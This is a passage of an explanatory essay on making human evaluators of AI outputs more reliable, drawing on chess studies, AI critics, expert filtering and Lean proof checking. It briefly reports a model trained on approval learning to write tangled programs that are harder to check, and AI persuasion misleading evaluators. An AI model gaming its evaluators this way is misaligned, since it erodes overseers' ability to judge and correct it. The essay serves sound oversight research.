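Chess offers a more exact comparison, because people play it at very different speeds and computers can judge the quality of their moves. A good club player has an Elo rating of 1600, a master 2200 and a contender for the world championship 2800. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

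*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) estimates how much worse people play when they have less time. The last column of the table is calculated from its figures, which have margins of error of about 25 points.

| Time for 60 moves | Quality of play, compared with 150 minutes | Gain per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 575 points lower | |
| 25 minutes | 240 points lower | 144 points (from 5 minutes) |
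| 150 minutes | | 93 points (from 25 minutes) |

Each doubling of time helps, but later doublings help less. If a player with 150 minutes kept gaining 93 points per doubling, ten times as long would add about 310 points. That would raise a good club player from 1600 to about 1910, still well short of a master. Reaching 2800 would take about 13 doublings, or some 8,000 times as long. That is more than two years of continuous thought for a single game, and longer if the gains keep shrinking.

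The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found a similar gap in the 1940s. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot concluded that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, 180 times as long.

Grandmasters play surprisingly well even when they have much less time. Gobet discusses data that Chabris and Hearst collected from real games between the same top players, who made 5.02 serious mistakes per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones, where they had less than a sixth of the time. Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial decline and evidence that grandmasters depend on calculating ahead. Gobet argues that players who relied mainly on calculation would have declined far more, so grandmasters must rely mostly on recognizing patterns they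 have learned. He adds that the computer used to find the mistakes detected only gross errors, whereas an accumulation of small errors often decides games at this level.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* also supports the importance of recognition. Players' results in games with less than 5% of the usual time accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings, so the best players at normal speed are mostly the best at fast chess too. Time may still matter, because everyone could play worse by a similar amount when rushed without changing the ranking.

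Chess ability comes largely from study and practice, so these results don't compare time with intelligence. They show that thinking longer during a game is a poor substitute for the skill a player already has. But someone with a very fast mind could also use the extra time to study, and Deutsch could fairly say that the club player would become much better over two years of thought.

### Hard positions and slow moves

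The difficulty of a chess position can matter more than a player's speed or skill. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the perfect move. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online chess server. They measured the difficulty of a position by the share of legal moves that would throw away a win or a draw.

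Raising that share by 0.2 increased mistakes more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Weak players (rated 1200) with 5 to 8 seconds left made fewer mistakes in fairly safe positions than much stronger players (1800) with 42 to 58 seconds left made in dangerous ones. In games with three minutes per side, mistakes became much more common as the clock ran out, but extra time made little difference above about ten seconds.

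By analogy, having the model write answers that are easier to check might prevent more false approvals than making evaluators faster or more capable. Training a model on approval can make its answers harder to check, as it did when Wen and colleagues' model learned to write tangled programs.

Extra time reduced stronger players' mistakes by a larger proportion than weaker players', which suggests that a better evaluator would benefit more from speed. But greater ability can also come with its own errors. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones, even though they had a forced win and nothing to gain from the mistake. Anderson and colleagues did not expect this and could not explain it as strategy.

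Records of how long people take can be misleading. Regan found that chess players rated 2000 to 2200 played at a superhuman level, about 3235, when they moved within ten seconds, but at only about 1410 when they thought for at least fifteen minutes. *Speed and Quality of Complex Strategic Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) found the same pattern among professionals, even after accounting for the complexity of the position and the time left on the clock.

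Players choose when to stop thinking, and they think longest when no good move is apparent, according to Silicon Canals' account of the professional study, which covered more than 215,000 moves. The results therefore don't mean that thinking makes people play worse, and players with more time overall made better moves. A developer who noticed that evaluators' quickest verdicts were the most accurate would be wrong to shorten the time limit. Slow verdicts are also useful for identifying outputs that probably need a second reviewer.

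### What speed leaves alone

A faster evaluator may also tire sooner by the clock. If the usual decline in attention after 20 to 35 minutes depends on how much thinking people have done, an evaluator who thinks ten times as fast would reach it in 2 to 3.5 minutes. Checking the 1,000 outputs would take them about two days but feel like 21. Vinge expected a merely faster mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". In his example, the mind runs a million times as fast as its keepers', so three weeks would feel like more than 57,000 years.

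Nobody knows whether fatigue would work this way. Fatigue may depend partly on the body, which would still need ordinary sleep. An emulated mind might avoid the problem if its operators could restart it from a rested copy, but no human emulation exists.

Evaluators spend much of their time waiting, and thinking faster can't shorten the wait. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes checking a piece of code, four of them thinking and six waiting for tests to run. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 6.4 minutes, and even instant thought couldn't cut it below six. The programmer could review something else while the tests run, but this doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last. Finding out how an AI agent behaves over a month of use takes a month, however fast the evaluator thinks.

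An evaluator who reads ten times as fast could also take in ten times as many of the AI's claims in one sitting, and Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was more persuasive when it could supply more claims. The evaluator could also look up more of those claims. Whether the extra reading or the extra checking would have the larger effect depends on how they use the time. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who did research tended to become more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

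Persuasion may even be what sets the ceiling in the catching formula. Suppose that in each minute, an undecided evaluator has about a 6% chance of noticing the flaw and about a 4% chance of accepting the argument and no longer looking for one. Over time they notice 6 flaws for every 4 arguments they accept. The chance that they have noticed the flaw by minute t is

0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) × (1 − e^(−(0.06 + 0.04)t)) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/10)),

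which is the curve for the ordinary evaluator in the table. Thinking ten times as fast multiplies both rates by ten, so the evaluator makes up their mind sooner but still ends up wrong in 40% of cases. To reach a ceiling of 0.9 at the original pace, they would have to notice flaws at 9% a minute and give in to arguments at only 1%. That requires a change in how they respond to what they read.

### Minds beyond Einstein's

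Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that greater intelligence would produce such a change. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes enhancing people so that they could work out how to make superintelligent AI safe.

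Yudkowsky and Soares begin with questions that nobody can settle by trial and error. If a plan for controlling a superintelligence is wrong, people may not survive to correct it, so they have to know beforehand whether it will work. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't reliably tell, and compare them to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists now do, should feel different from merely thinking one knows, but the alchemists couldn't feel the difference.

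Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a human weakness rather than a law of nature. Scientists cling to their theories until the evidence is overwhelming, yet Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence and much thought. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing or falling for confirmation bias. Such people would still make mistakes, but might no longer be systematically overconfident on unfamiliar problems.

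If this is right, it matters most for outputs that nobody can check otherwise, such as a long argument that a new AI system is safe. An evaluator's ceiling for detecting flaws in such an argument might be 0.05, and making the evaluator ten times faster or allowing ten times as long would not raise it.

History gives the argument mixed support. Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein devoted much of his last thirty years to a unified theory of physics that never worked. General relativity is famous because it turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence about how often brilliant people are sure of ideas that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are talking about people who surpass Newton and Einstein, but such people don't exist yet, so they have no record to examine.

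The research on bias is less encouraging. Stanovich and West found that people with greater cognitive ability were hardly less prone to myside bias and no better at seeing their own biases. But they studied people within the ordinary range of ability, where a weak effect could have gone unnoticed and still add up over a large increase in ability. If each standard deviation of ability reduced bias by 0.05 standard deviations, someone with an IQ of 190, six standard deviations above average, would be 0.3 standard deviations less biased than average. About 38% of ordinary people would still be less biased than that person.

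For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, then, the trend would have to change somewhere beyond the people tested so far. Vinge's dog is a reason to think it could. A dog presumably never catches itself rationalizing, but people sometimes do, so this ability must have appeared somewhere between the two. Further changes to the mind might strengthen it.

But the difference between a dog and a person is much larger than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. They expect enhanced people to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, which is part of their argument that such people would keep ordinary human motives. A brain similar enough to keep those motives may also keep the wish to be right, attachment to one's own ideas and the other sources of rationalization.

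Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice. They also don't expect it to help while companies are racing to build more powerful AI. In their plan, governments first stop that race, and then many enhanced researchers spend years or decades on the problem.

Researchers could test part of the idea now. They could give people of widely varying ability, including some of the world's best mathematicians and scientists, plausible arguments from an unfamiliar field, half of which contain a hidden flaw. Without being warned about bias, each person would say whether each argument holds and how sure they are. If the most able people are right nearly every time they feel certain, and the others are not, Yudkowsky and Soares would have their first direct evidence. If the most able people are wrong as often as the others when they feel certain, the case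 for quality would depend entirely on what happens beyond the human range.

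## Choosing a remedy: a worked case

The enhanced researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine don't exist yet, so a developer whose evaluators make mistakes has to start with another remedy. A replay test can help it choose one. Suppose the developer has collected 100 wrong outputs that its evaluators approved. Groups of new evaluators judge the same outputs, each group with one condition changed, and each group gives one verdict per output. The results below are invented.

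| Condition | Errors caught, out of 100 | Gain over control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (control) | 15 | | |
| Triple time | 25 | 10 | −1 to 21 |
| Missing facts supplied | 55 | 40 | 28 to 52 |
| Model's argument hidden | 35 | 20 | 8 to 32 |
| Evaluators with higher reasoning scores | 30 | 15 | 4 to 26 |

### Why the gains have no total

Several groups may have caught the same errors, so adding the four gains together doesn't show how many errors the four limits explain. For example, the groups with the facts, with extra time and without the model's argument might all catch the aspirin reply, which would then count toward three of the gains. The gains total 85 and the control group caught 15 errors, but it is a coincidence that these add up to all 100 errors.

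If the group with the facts caught every error that any other group caught, a group given all four changes would catch 55 errors and miss 45. If the gains did not overlap, it would catch all 100. The table is consistent with both cases. Two changes can also achieve more together than their separate gains suggest, but only testing a group that gets both would show this.

The confidence intervals are wide because 100 is a small number. If a changed group catches a share p₁ of the errors and the control group catches p₀, the margin of error for the gain is about

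1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/100].

This is 12 percentage points for the missing facts. The interval for extra time includes zero, so its gain could be due to chance. Hiding the argument led to five more caught errors than using better reasoners, but the margin of error on that difference is 13, so the developer can't tell which works better. Halving the margins would take 400 outputs.

If a few people judged many outputs each, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because one unusually sharp evaluator could raise a whole group's total. All four gains also depend on the same control group. If that group caught 15 errors by bad luck but would normally catch 20, every gain is 5 points too high.

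### What to try first

The developer should start by supplying the missing facts, which clearly has the largest effect and doesn't require new evaluators. But it first has to check how the evaluators judged right outputs. Suppose the batch also contained 100 right outputs, of which the control group rejected 10, the group with the facts rejected 12, and the group without the model's argument rejected 25. Supplying the facts then raised d′, which measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, from 0.25 to 1.30. Hiding the argument raised it only to 0.29, so those evaluators had mostly become stricter.

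The gain of 40 is probably close to the most that supplying facts could achieve. The developer already knew what was wrong with each output, so it could give people the right fact. With new outputs, someone has to work out which fact is missing.

The better reasoners' gain of 15 is this test's closest estimate of what enhancement would do, but it is a poor one because people who score well on reasoning tests may also know more medicine. If the gain is real, the developer can get it now by hiring more people like them.

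Once evaluators have the facts, the developer should repeat the test with that condition as the new control, because the remaining errors may have a different main cause. Extra time may also help evaluators more once they know what to look for.

### Price, delay and typical failure

The developer also has to consider how much each remedy costs and how soon it would work. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

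| Remedy | Limit it mainly eases | Cost | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Knowledge | Low | Days | Omits a fact nobody thought to include |
| Specialists | Knowledge | Up to about $400 an hour | Weeks | They defer to the model |
| Panel of evaluators | Lapses of attention | Several times one person's pay | Days | Members share an error |
| AI critic | Attention, time, some reasoning | Usually far below a person's pay | Days | Shares the model's blind spots |
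| Proof checker | Reasoning | Translating the claim and proof into code | Hours to months | Checks a claim nobody meant |
| Stimulants | Attention, slightly | Prescription and side effects | Weeks | Overconfidence, less systematic work |
| Large quality enhancement | Reasoning, perhaps prior belief | Unknown | Decades, if it works | Old biases may survive |

Specialists can supply a missing fact without anyone having to identify it beforehand. Having a specialist spend 15 minutes on each of 10,000 answers at $400 an hour would cost $1 million. Some of that money is wasted if specialists defer to the AI, as even very experienced radiologists often seemed to do in the mammogram experiment, so the developer should have them record their own answers before they see the AI's.

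A panel is a poor choice for these 100 errors. If each person has a 15% chance of catching an error, a majority vote of nine people will catch fewer than 1 in 100. Giving confident members more weight won't help if they lack the same fact as everyone else.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads an output and points out possible flaws to the evaluator. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results: CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. It also faced a trade-off, because a critic that reports more flaws also invents more.

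Critics have become much stronger since then, but they can still miss the same errors as the model they check. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI evaluators inherit the biases of the models they assess. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a different model catches more errors, using 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another company's model raised the total to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do reliably better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may simply have been a better reviewer.

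Using several models gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

A critic can also waste the evaluator's attention. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models base most of their criticisms of research papers on the appendix, which human reviewers treat as less important than the main text. An evaluator who works through these criticisms may have little time left for the central argument. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make AI reviewers criticize correct code more often.

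People can still benefit from an imperfect critic. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) describes a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which AI feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. More specific comments help a paper's author, but they don't necessarily mean the reviewers found more errors.

### Dividing the work

An AI can judge the outputs it is sure about and leave the rest to people, instead of advising people on every output. Jain and colleagues tried this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people decided by majority vote.

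| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI and unaided people | 89.3% |
| AI and people with evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The division worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low (71.3% compared with 60.5%), although they were worse overall. Dividing the work this way would also make specialists affordable. If the developer sent them the same share of its 10,000 answers, the bill would fall from $1 million to about $146,000.

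Its weakness is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. By these percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences that people never saw. A model trained on this feedback could learn to make more mistakes of that kind. The developer should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine ways for the AI to help people with the hard sentences. Only showing search results and quotations from sources, without the AI's opinion, reliably made people more accurate, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This is a more realistic estimate of the benefit of supplying facts than the invented gain of 40, because the AI had to find the evidence without knowing what was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong.

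As people gained practice, even the quotations stopped making a measurable difference. By a later round, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

### Filtering before expert review

AI systems can propose more solutions to research problems than experts can read, and most of them may be wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while discarding no more than a fixed share of right ones. An AI model splits each solution into parts and looks for errors in the parts and the whole. A separate step then checks each suspected error, and the filter rejects the solution if any error is real and serious enough to invalidate it. This works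 better than asking for a single verdict because the model judges a specific suspected error more reliably than a whole solution.

The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that an AI can't handle reliably. They compared the filter with a vote among repeated AI judgments, allowing each method to discard at most 5% of correct solutions. On average, the filter passed 46% fewer wrong solutions to experts than the vote did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the checking step.

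The saving depends on how rare right solutions are. If a share p of solutions is right, and the filter rejects a share R of wrong ones and F of right ones, the number an expert has to read for each right solution that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R)/(p(1 − F)).

Suppose 1 solution in 100 is right and F, the share of right solutions wrongly rejected, is 5%. On research-level problems, voting rejected 36% of wrong solutions and the untrained filter rejected 58%. To find each right solution, an expert would read about 68 solutions after voting, or about 45 after the filter.

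The wrong solutions that pass the filter have errors the AI couldn't find, so experts may catch a smaller share of them than of wrong solutions in general. The filter may also discard a larger share of right solutions in practice than in the study, because the researchers set its threshold using the same right solutions they used to check that it discarded no more than 5%.

### When a proof checker takes over the reasoning

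In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do all the checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel uses the axioms of logic to check that the proof has no gaps.

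The proof has about 17 million lines. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need almost 24 years to read it. Someone ten times as fast would still need more than two years and, at one slip per million lines, would make 17 slips. The Lean community certified the proof within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It used several independent checkers, which don't get tired and aren't affected by a confident tone, and a bug in one was unlikely to change the result.

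People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One formal version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false, so no valid proof of it exists. Another version states only that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless evaluator might think the intended theorem had been proved.

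People had settled the formal wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a statement of it that they helped add to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved this standard statement. The evaluators therefore had to understand only a short statement and the definitions behind it, and could rely on the checkers to verify the 17 million lines.

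The Navier–Stokes problem shows why the wording matters. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took 17 hours. The Lean check established that the theorem is true, but people had to read the official problem to see that a version with an outside force counts as a solution, though Scientific American describes the force as an often-ignored part of the problem.

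People may also struggle to understand a proof that has been verified. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had earlier used AI to prove a related result about fluids without viscosity. Lean confirmed the proof, but Scientific American reports that Buckmaster found the AI's English version barely readable, and the two began working through it step by step.

Most theorems have no agreed formal statement, so an AI has to write one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this on 227 statements from university textbooks. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Newer models do far better. When a judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus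 5.5, further review found real errors in only four. But the reviewers were AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which may have missed errors in its own translations for the same reasons it made them.

Whole research papers are harder. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 papers into Lean, which accepted every proof. Experts then found that 21 of the 494 translated items did not match the papers. In one, the AI had assumed key facts it was supposed to prove.

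None of this helps with the aspirin reply, because nobody can state "safe advice for a feverish child" precisely enough for Lean. The same is true of most outputs that evaluators judge.

### Errors that no other remedy reaches

Suppose the developer gives a final group every available aid: the facts, ample time, an AI critic from another company, and specialists who commit to an answer first. The group catches 92 of the 100 errors. Experts recheck the other eight and find that three were correct answers that the answer key had marked wrong. Enhancement is most likely to help with the remaining five.

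One of the five might be a long argument that a new AI system will stay safe as it becomes more capable. The argument fails because two assumptions, made in distant parts of it, conflict in a situation nobody has considered. No reference work mentions the conflict. Reviewers who divide the argument among themselves each see only one of the assumptions, and no one can define "safe" precisely enough for a proof checker. The AI critics miss the flaw too. That leaves quality enhancement as the only remedy that might let a person reach the right verdict.

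The case for speed enhancement is narrower. Enhancement would be the only remedy where one person has to make a judgment within seconds, no machine can make it for them, and pausing the AI would itself do serious harm.

The developer could also refuse to approve arguments that nobody can check. This protects the feedback without improving anyone's judgment, but the developer may have to give up a valuable system that was in fact safe.

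A replay test can't show how common such errors are. An output enters the batch only after somebody discovers that it is wrong, so errors beyond everyone's ability never appear in it. Five in 100 could therefore be a serious underestimate. The developer can look for more errors by re-examining old approvals whenever a better checking method becomes available. Nie and colleagues' system reviewed 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found that each contained mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, although the main conclusions survived correction. It also found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Experts could recognize these mistakes once the system pointed them out, so better AI tools may expose some errors that now seem to need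 a better mind to find.
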